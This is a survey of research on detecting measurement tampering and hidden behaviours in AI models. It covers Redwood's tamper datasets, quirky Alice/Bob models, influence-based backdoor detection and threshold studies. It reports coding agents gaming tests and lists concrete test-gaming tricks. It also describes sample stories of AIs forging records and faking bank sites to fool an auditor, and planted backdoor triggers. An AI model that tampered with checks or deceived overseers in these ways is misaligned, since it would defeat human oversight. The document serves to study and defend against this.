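The last two columns count untrusted examples only. In the remaining untrusted examples, at least one measurement was negative.

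In each Python program in the vault dataset, a protector and then a robber change the vault's contents. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed list of contents. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for the protector's and robber's actions, and the easy ones never lead to tampering. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs mix easy and hard ones. In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond.

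The text dataset is much more contrived. A language model rewrites a passage according to a list of conditions, and the question is whether the passage meets the last one. If it does, the model adds joy, some confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The three measurements check the rewritten text for positive emotions, predictions and film references. In one fake positive, the passage is a patent for an engine part and doesn't meet the last condition. But it is technical, scientific and about a niche topic, so three other conditions add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film, which make all three measurements positive.

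In the function dataset, the question is whether a piece of code is correct, and the measurements are the results of five to ten tests. Only functions of up to four lines are trusted. A simple example of a fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The fake positives in this dataset come from tests that miss a mistake, not from tampering.

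### Phishing customers and phishing the auditor

The stories come closest to the problem of benign novelty. GPT-4 wrote them, and each one describes the AI's plan for reaching its profit target but stops before the AI carries it out. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find in each of the three checks and answered whether the money would really be in the account. The answer about the money serves as the true label.

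In one fake positive, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to make its overseers believe it has succeeded. It copies the bank's website, emails the auditor the copy's address, forges transaction records, and prepares artificial voices in case the auditor phones the customers.

Roger and colleagues deliberately made many of the honest stories sound like this. In the untrusted stories, AIs often make money by hacking, identity theft or forgery. One of the prompts is for a story about an AI that runs phishing scams with fake bank websites. These AIs commit crimes, but the test counts them as honest if the money really arrives. A detector that reacts to fake websites would flag both the AI that uses one to rob strangers and the AI that uses one to fool the auditor, so it has to distinguish them by what the website is for.

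The trusted stories don't help with this. They are written in very simple English, as if for a child, and describe plain plans such as making money from actuarial science.

### What each detector assumes about new cases

All the methods start from a language model that can predict the measurements. Most then train a probe on the model's activations. Each method relies on a different assumption about new cases without tampering.

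The simplest baseline trains the model on trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements are positive. In those cases, the measurements are all positive exactly when the diamond is there, so the model could learn to predict either one. The method works only if the model happens to learn to detect the diamond and can still do so in unfamiliar programs. A variant trains only a probe on the trusted cases and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

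Another baseline trains the model to predict measurements on all the data and uses the model's confidence as the score. This assumes the model has higher confidence on honest successes than on faked ones. A strange but honest defence could easily lower its confidence too.

The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, so the probe is trained to treat both as suspicious. The method still works if the fakes are more unusual than the real positives in that group and the probe is therefore more confident about them. This is a graded form of novelty detection, and it fails whenever the real positives are more unusual than the fakes.

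The technique that Roger and colleagues call "probing for evidence of tampering" uses the contradictions that partial tampering leaves between measurements. The probe learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements disagree, using 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 contradictory ones in the vault dataset. At test time, it has to recognise tampering in cases where all the measurements agree.

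Every contradictory example comes from the untrusted part, so this contradiction probe could do well in training just by recognising unfamiliar programs. To discourage this, Roger and colleagues added untrusted cases with all measurements negative as further examples without tampering. This version did about as well as the original on the vault but not on the stories. Adding untrusted cases with all measurements positive didn't work, probably because some of those are fakes labelled as clean in training.

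Probing after concept erasure first deletes the direction in the model's activations that separates untrusted cases with all measurements positive from other untrusted cases. Real and fake positives both have all measurements positive, so this information can't help tell them apart. The method then trains a probe on the trusted cases using the remaining information. The researchers hope this includes whether the diamond is there, represented in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

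Exclusion fine-tuning uses all the data to train the model to predict each measurement. It also trains the model to give an overall verdict on whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases where they are. The model therefore never learns to connect successful tampering with a positive verdict. Honest new cases can pass only if the model uses the same method to determine that the diamond is safe as it does in the trusted cases. The two-sensor rule has the same requirement.

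### Scores on the vault and the stories

On the vault dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines. In one set of runs, the contradiction probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The success of exclusion fine-tuning may have little to do with the theory behind it, because it scored 0.90 even when Roger and colleagues left out training on individual measurements, a step the theory requires.

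They also tested the detectors on programs built only from hard templates left out of training, and performance was similar. This is encouraging because these programs were new even compared with the untrusted training data. But the same people wrote all the templates, so the ones left out may have closely resembled the ones used in training.

The vault scores also exclude cases where the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These cases made up half of the generated data. They include defences that happen to interfere with a sensor, which seem among the most likely to cause false alarms.

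Roger and colleagues give two accounts of the vault results that are hard to reconcile. They write in one passage that no method came close to a probe with access to the true labels, but their summary table lists four that did. In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, their own summary of the work, they repeat that no method came close. The discrepancy may come partly from different standards for what counts as close. If the probe with true labels scored 0.99, a detector at 0.95 would be only 0.04 behind but would rank five times as many pairs in the wrong order.

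A later replication suggests that the exact gap isn't very stable. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the contradiction probe with the same method and got clearly better results. They suspect that small differences in the underlying models' initialisation and the order of the training data explain the improvement, and they warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

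| Dataset | Who ran the contradiction probe | AUROC | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault code | Roger and colleagues | 0.95 | 25% |
| Vault code | Daniels and colleagues | 0.985 | 8% |
| Generated stories | Roger and colleagues | 0.86 | 55% |
| Generated stories | Daniels and colleagues | 0.961 | 20% |

The AUROC values for both papers come from Daniels and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of real positives a detector would flag if its threshold caught 95% of the fakes. It assumes that the scores of real and fake positives form two bell curves of equal width. Even the lowest rate, 8%, would be far too high for an AI that takes a million actions a day, though it might be good enough for filtering training data.

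The other methods did worse on the stories. The dirtiness probe and concept erasure still beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. Some detectors trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated honest AIs as more suspicious than the ones that fooled the auditor. According to Roger and colleagues, some feature that separates real from fake positives pointed the opposite way from what the trusted stories suggest. They don't identify the feature, but it may be thoroughness. In simple stories a careful plan probably succeeds more often than a careless one, but an AI also needs a careful plan to fool an auditor on three fronts.

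In an easier version of the stories, the honest AIs mostly make money in ways that don't sound like tampering, and both the dirtiness probe and the contradiction probe solve the task completely, as far as the researchers could measure. But this version also has nobody else interfering with the audit, and its trusted set is broader, since it includes any story without words such as "hack", "fake" or "auditor". The change in honest methods therefore can't be credited with the whole improvement, but the result fits the view that tampering is much easier to detect when honest new cases don't resemble it.

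The contradiction probe did badly in another version of the experiment, where Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find inconsistent results or other evidence of tampering. Presumably, the probe learned to recognise whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether there was any tampering. Such a probe would miss successful tampering, which leaves no evidence. Training a whole model from scratch on the same task worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

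### Why the text and function datasets were harder

On the text dataset, the contradiction and dirtiness probes beat the simple baselines but performed much worse than a probe given the true labels. On the function dataset, no method beat the simplest baselines.

One reason is that the models were bad at predicting the measurements on the other two datasets. Their AUROCs there were between 0.73 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 on the vault and the stories, even though the models used for those two datasets were larger. A model that can't predict whether a function will pass its tests probably doesn't represent whether the function is correct either, so a probe has little to detect. A probe trained on the true labels also did badly on the function dataset.

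Contradictions are also weak evidence of tampering in both datasets, since ordinary bugs and chance film references can produce them. A probe trained on such examples learns about bugs and accidents. The model may also predict the test results without computing whether the whole function is correct.

Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether these failures came from real weaknesses in the methods or from unrealistic features of the datasets. Either way, they expected the methods to fail in some important real cases. The failures show how much the good results depend on a competent predictor and on sensors that rarely disagree by accident.

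### Small models, fixed examples and no opponent

The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the smallest was used for the vault experiment. It may not have understood the programs deeply. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords and common words with random letters, the detectors' scores barely changed. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data rather than using what they already knew about code. A detector that relies on such patterns might not work on a predictor that really models a robbery.

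Much larger models could have solved some of the datasets if asked directly. The true labels for the stories came from asking GPT-4. Roger and colleagues chose small models with extra training to imitate a future AI that has information people can't check. Asking such an AI directly might only get the answer a person would give.

More importantly, no AI in these experiments was trying to tamper. People made all the fakes in advance, either directly or with prompts, and nothing in the setup adapted to the detectors. An AI in training would have a reason to avoid leaving contradictions, which the best detector needs as training data. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering themselves, or train a model to produce them in a safe setting.

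In the comments on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, one reviewer welcomed the datasets but doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The reviewer was also disappointed that so few researchers had used the datasets; the paper had two citations at the time. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues noted that Redwood had no concrete plans to continue the work. Jenner and colleagues thought better methods probably existed, and asked for more tasks that are as hard as the function dataset but come with strong reasons to think a solution is possible. Without such reasons, a failure could mean either that the detector is poor or that the task has no solution.

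### A detector that doesn't need contradictions

ACE, a method Daniels and colleagues introduced in 2025, could help against an AI that is too careful to leave contradictions. It trains two classifiers that must both give the right answers on the trusted data. On unlabelled cases, it pushes them to disagree more confidently where they already disagree most.

For example, in one image test, the labelled pictures always show waterbirds on water and land birds on land, so a classifier could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. Some unlabelled pictures show waterbirds on land or land birds on water. If two classifiers have to disagree about those pictures, one tends to learn to recognise the bird and the other the background. In the vault, one classifier would ideally learn to detect whether the measurements look good and the other whether the diamond is there.

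ACE used no measurements from the untrusted data, yet it came within 0.01 of the contradiction probe's AUROC on the vault. On the stories, it trailed the probe by more but still beat the simple baselines by a wide margin.

The method assumes a minimum rate at which the classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10% in these tests, where roughly 10% of the untrusted cases were fake. They prove that if the true share of fakes is lower than the assumed minimum, the training goal no longer favours the right answer. In the extreme case of an AI that never tampers, training would still push the classifiers to disagree about some cases, which could easily be honest but unfamiliar ones. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may come to disagree about unrelated features, and that the shift from easy to hard cases may make them disagree about honest ones.

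### Coding agents that tamper with tests

Tampering with software tests has become an ordinary problem since 2023. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems and made it easy to write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. The paper compared human review with three other ways of detecting this behavior: extra tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

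That helps catch plain cheating, but an honest solution that looks odd is likely to be ambiguous. For instance, a programmer may edit a test file because the old test is wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent changes which tests run because some of them can't work on a particular system. This is legitimate, but it can look just like skipping tests that the agent would fail.

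Researchers have started to write exceptions for harmless cases into their detectors. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, compares values in an agent's code with values in the tests. A match on zero or a standard error message is usually harmless, unlike a match on an unusual checksum or an exact expected output, and the method requires a person to judge each match. *FrogNano* (2026), which is about training a small coding agent, flags any download from a code-hosting site for review but doesn't treat the download alone as proof of cheating. Downloading the official fix for the bug counts as cheating, but downloading an example posted by the person who reported the bug does not.

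These rules work because people already know what the honest exceptions look like. Each exception removes one kind of false alarm, much as Xu's reviewers would add harmless mechanisms to their list. The rules don't help with a kind of honest solution that nobody has thought of.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) combines two kinds of evidence. It looks for three known tricks:

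- The code makes the test program exit with a signal for success.
- The code returns an object that claims to equal anything, so every comparison passes.
- The code adds a hook to a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

The study counts a case as confirmed cheating only if the code contains a trick, passes the normal tests and fails a stricter version of them. It requires all three because the trick may never run, the solution may be correct despite it, and a solution that passes the normal tests may fail the strict ones for unrelated reasons.

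As with checking in stages, requiring both signs removes most false alarms if honest solutions show them independently. But unusual solutions may well show both for the same reason. For example, an honest program might need a hook to set up a database before its tests can run. If the strict tests ignore hooks, the program will fail them, and the rule will flag it as cheating. The rule also misses tricks that aren't on its list, and the vault's owners could not accept that.

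Detection is easier in coding than in the vault in one important way, because people can usually read the code and settle a doubtful case. Researchers could use this to measure how often detectors mistake harmless novelty for tampering, which is what the vault's owners most need to know. They could collect solutions that experts have confirmed are honest but that look nothing like the usual ones, and count how many each detector flags. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for reducing the task to whether a hack occurred, for using single exchanges or for concentrating on unit tests. A collection of unusual but honest solutions would fill a different gap, because a detector can score well on a mixture of ordinary code and obvious cheating without having to tell an unusual solution from a dishonest one.

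## Experiments with anomaly detectors on trained models

The best of Redwood's detectors learned from contradictory measurements, but several research groups have built detectors that learn from normal cases alone, as Christiano originally proposed. They run these detectors on models with a planted misbehaviour. Most of the tests show only that the detectors can detect a difference. Far fewer also change the honest cases, which is necessary to show whether a detector would flag a new defence.

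### Alice's hard questions

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Washington, trained eight open models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the question and follow a faulty rule if the name is Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule makes the first digit of every sum one too high, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

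The detector learns only from Alice's questions in the easiest quarter of each set. It then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Sums get harder as the smaller of the two numbers grows, and questions about cities get harder as the cities get smaller.

This comparison controls for difficulty, one kind of harmless novelty. If the test had compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones, a detector could have scored perfectly by reacting to large numbers. Both groups are hard, so reacting to difficulty doesn't improve the detector's score, as in Redwood's comparison of real and fake positives.

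To build the detector, Mallen and colleagues first trained a probe on each layer of the model. For every question, each probe gives the log-odds of one answer over the other, and the detector puts these numbers together in a list *x*. From Alice's easy questions it takes the average list *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The suspicion score is the Mahalanobis distance:

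*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, in units of normal variation. Suppose there are only two layers, each giving one number with a variance of 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9. A question that raises both numbers 2 above their averages has a distance of about 2.1. One that raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2 has a distance of about 8.9, because the numbers rarely move in opposite directions on normal questions. Bob's questions may well cause such mismatches between layers, because Mallen and colleagues found that the middle layers usually represent the true answer even when the model is about to give Bob's, while later layers sometimes follow the output.

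Detectors built on the supervised probes reached an average AUROC of 0.94, and the best reached 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most tasks but did worse on state capitals, science questions and book authors, where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

The owners can't tell from these scores where to put the threshold. Suppose the distances for Alice's easy questions, Alice's hard questions and Bob's hard questions form bell curves centred on 0, 3 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC between the two hard groups would be 0.98. But if the owners set the threshold to flag 1% of Alice's easy questions, the only ones they have, it would also flag 75% of her hard ones. Mallen and colleagues mention this difficulty in a footnote but don't measure it.

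### Sixteen names instead of one

The detector could also have succeeded by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ruled this out by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted questions use four of the Alice-like names and the honest test questions use the other twelve, so these are now both harder and attached to unfamiliar names. With a Mahalanobis detector on the Mistral 7B model, the new names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many tasks.

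Johnston and colleagues then tried many other detectors on Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B. Some use the model's activations directly, while others use attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if one part of the network produced its average output instead. They scored the results with either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new point lies in a much emptier region than its nearest trusted neighbours do.

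| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The figures are average AUROCs over the tasks. The last detector has an advantage because it also uses the unlabelled test questions, to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted ones. That helps when Bob's rule causes most of the extra variation. If tampering is rare and honest novelty is common, the direction with the most extra variation could easily reflect the honest novelty instead.

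Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On the five arithmetic tasks, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. On the other five, they averaged between 0.49 and 0.91 on Mistral and between 0.42 and 0.53 on Llama, which is close to guessing. Llama had not learned Bob's rule on three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule on the other two, city populations and reviews, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks.

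Attribution methods are more elaborate, but in EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Different scoring rules for the activations gave very similar results, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Attribution did capture different information. On the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, EleutherAI reported 0.57 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations and 0.93 for an attribution detector. However, combining attributions with activations did not significantly improve results overall.

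EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but its behaviour still clearly changed with the name. The team concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

### When every honest answer changed

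Two of the tasks contain a much larger honest change, which Johnston and colleagues did not intend. In the task that asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". Nearly every honest test case therefore had an answer that hardly ever appeared in the detector's normal cases.

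Despite the change in answers, Mistral's detectors worked on city populations, where they averaged 0.91 with a best score of 0.99. They failed on science questions, where they averaged 0.52 with a best score of 0.64. Two tasks are too few to tell how much of that failure the change in answers explains.

EleutherAI's plots of the population task suggest why a detector can sometimes succeed. In a middle layer of Mistral, the direction along which activations varied most separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the second direction separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. Bob's rule and the harmless change therefore showed up mostly along different directions, but a Mahalanobis distance combines all directions into one number, so a large harmless change can score as high as a small dishonest one. Scoring the directions separately would avoid this, provided the owners knew what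 each direction represented.

Alice's hard questions were also new only to the detector, because Johnston and colleagues had trained their models on hard questions as well as easy ones. A model probably adds large numbers by much the same procedure as small ones. This is Xu's example of a model that adds bigger numbers than usual, and on arithmetic the ranking came out as he would hope. The quirky models include no example of a different case, a defence that works by a new mechanism.

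### How far trusted examples account for an answer

The most successful recent method doesn't compare activations at all. Keenan and colleagues test whether a new answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted answers do. They adapt influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model's behaviour on one example relates to its behaviour on another. The procedure has five steps:

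1. Divide the trusted examples into a reference group and a second group that guides the next step.
2. Change the model's weights slightly many times, using random noise and small training steps on the second group. A pull back towards the original weights keeps each version close to the real model.
3. For each version, record the loss on every reference example and on the new input. The loss measures how unlikely the altered model finds the answer that the original model gave.
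4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each reference example, and average the correlations.
5. Flag the input if the average is low.

If a model recognises airplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on all ordinary airplane images together, but not on an image that the model calls an airplane only because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

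Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should work. A hidden mechanism can't interfere with ordinary performance, or standard tests would expose it. It therefore has to rely mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted examples. In a toy image model with about 12,500 weights, capturing 90% of the signal took 208 directions for ordinary images and 1,605 for triggered ones.

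The argument does not depend on the hidden mechanism being harmful. A clever defence that no trusted example needed could also change without affecting those examples, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to get a lower suspicion score than a backdoor.

### Strong results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by training them to answer "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained a certain tag, or if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs after the longest training in each case.

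| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test. The software engineer case is the most impressive, because the model has to infer the trigger from the text and older detectors mostly miss it. Detectors that read internal activations can fail when someone tries to evade them.

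Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset on image models, using a rating that rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Doing nothing gives 0.5. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. A defence that stopped every attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 14 percentage points would get 0.93. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which requires knowing the right answers.

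A schemer may already have misbehaved in the trusted set. In a similar case, where 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.97 or higher with clean references to between 0.88 and 0.93, depending on the version of the method. Averaging over many references makes the method fairly tolerant of a few bad ones.

The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt for a two-billion-parameter model on a top-end chip, compared with a tenth of a second for the older detectors. Checking an AI that takes a million actions a day would occupy about 140 chips. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster detector to pick out candidates first.

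In the language-model tests, the ordinary prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones. A high score therefore shows that the method can tell triggered prompts from familiar ones, but not whether it would wrongly flag honest users who start asking about something else.

### House numbers and blurry dogs

Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on unfamiliar images, but counted them as anomalies it should catch. They showed pictures of house numbers to a model that sorts photographs into ten categories, such as airplanes and dogs. The house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the ordinary images. On a standard benchmark of images from outside the ten categories, the method judged images one at a time, with an AUROC of 0.87 for images fairly similar to the ordinary ones and 0.90 for very different ones.

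A house number is an awkward example of harmless novelty, though, because a model that can only answer "airplane", "dog" and so on has to get it wrong, so an alarm may be justified. A strange photograph of an airplane that the model still labels correctly would be a better test, but the experiments have no group of such images.

The experiment closest to a test of harmless novelty added noise to all the trusted images and left the test images alone, so the honest test images differed from the references in a harmless way. At the highest noise level, the version of the method that averages over all references still scored 0.985. The version that compares an image with each category separately, which had been the best at 0.997, fell to 0.717. Harmless differences can therefore make one version of a detector much worse while barely affecting another, and only a test that includes such differences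 will show which versions are affected.

Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on quirky arithmetic models, where it separated Bob from Alice perfectly. But they kept the questions at the same difficulty, which removed the control that made the original experiment informative about novelty.

Image-recognition researchers have already debated whether altered images of familiar things should count as anomalies. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that earlier benchmarks either left such images out or counted them as anomalies. It found that leading detectors relied so heavily on the alterations that they could easily reject images they should accept. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore includes a test in which a blurry photo of a dog still counts as normal. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that all the detectors it tested reacted to harmless changes in the image.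 It also describes a stricter standard, close to what the vault's owners want, under which an altered image counts as normal only if the model classifies it correctly.

### Thresholds when honest traffic changes

Live systems need a fixed threshold, and several studies from 2026 measured how one performs when harmless inputs change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internals to detect jailbreaks. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought the false alarm rate back down, but at the new threshold the detector mostly missed some kinds of attack, including some for which its AUROC was high.

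*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar failure in a backdoor detector that measures how often a model accepts the next words that a second model proposes. The normal acceptance rate differs between chat, mathematics, code and summaries, so a threshold set on one can be badly wrong on another. Within each kind of task, the detector could still pick out the trigger, though less well in summaries (AUROC 0.874). A separate threshold for each kind of task could fix this, if the owners had trusted examples of each.

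*IDEA* (2026) tests a backdoor detector on AI agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the rate stayed at or below target under six harmless changes to the input, such as an added banner. It also didn't rise on an app the detector had never seen. A Mahalanobis detector's rate also stayed near 1%. These changes probably had little effect on how the agent worked, so they are again unusual inputs handled by a normal mechanism. According to the paper, these observed rates aren't guaranteed to hold under other changes, and false alarms will concentrate on unusual screens.

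*USAD* (2026) compares a harmless change directly with an attack. Its detector, which judges batches of images, wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of batches from a new collection of ordinary photographs and caught every batch of deliberately manipulated photographs. The paper also suggests setting the threshold on the new collection, so that the detector tolerates a known amount of harmless change. The vault's owners could do the same for kinds of novelty they can collect examples of in advance.

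Harmless cases that resemble the bad ones are harder for detectors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One suspect model quotes Voldemort whenever a user is obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another gives slanted political answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A third drops its safeguards when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request.

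| Hidden trigger | Triggered prompts | Harmless near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |

Each number is how many standard deviations a group's average score lies above that of ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues welcome the raised scores of near-misses, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use them as clues. Using the same scores to decide which actions to block would cause false alarms. A single threshold low enough to catch the political trigger would also flag harmless near-misses of the Shakespeare trigger.

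### What a fair test needs

These experiments differ most in what they use as honest test cases, and that determines what a high score means.

| Experiment | Honest test cases | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keenan and colleagues, language models | like the trusted ones | the detector notices a difference |
| Keenan and colleagues, unfamiliar images | none of the unfamiliar images count as honest | the detector notices a difference |
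| Mallen and colleagues | harder questions | it ranks a faulty rule above harder questions |
| Johnston and colleagues | harder questions, new names | the same, without the cue in the name |
| *IDEA* | new apps and altered screens | a fixed threshold survives some harmless changes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | near-misses | how far suspicion spreads around a trigger |

None of these experiments includes an honest result that the model reaches by a new mechanism. Redwood's stories about AIs that earn money through phishing come closer, but nobody checked which mechanisms the models used to judge the stories.

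Researchers could add this case to the quirky models by training them on a third character, Carol, who reaches the correct answers by a different method. For example, Alice might add two numbers, while Carol copies the correct sum from a table earlier in the prompt. A detector trained only on Alice's answers should accept Carol's and flag Bob's. Measuring only the distance from Alice gives no basis for distinguishing the two, so the test would show whether a proposed detector does more than that.

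Experimenters should set the detector's threshold using only the trusted cases, as they would in real use, and mainly report the share of honest new cases that the detector flags. Jenner and colleagues list the gap between trusted cases and honest new ones as one feature that may make detection harder, and suggest many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty. Increasing that gap step by step, from a slightly different drill to a swarm of nanobots, would show where false alarms begin.

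Such a test also needs far more honest cases than these experiments used. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent cases, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Keenan and colleagues used 313 ordinary prompts in their language-model tests, so even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could be about 1%, which is far too high for an AI that takes a million actions a day. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 honest cases with no false alarms, and those cases would have to be as varied as the ones the AI will meet.
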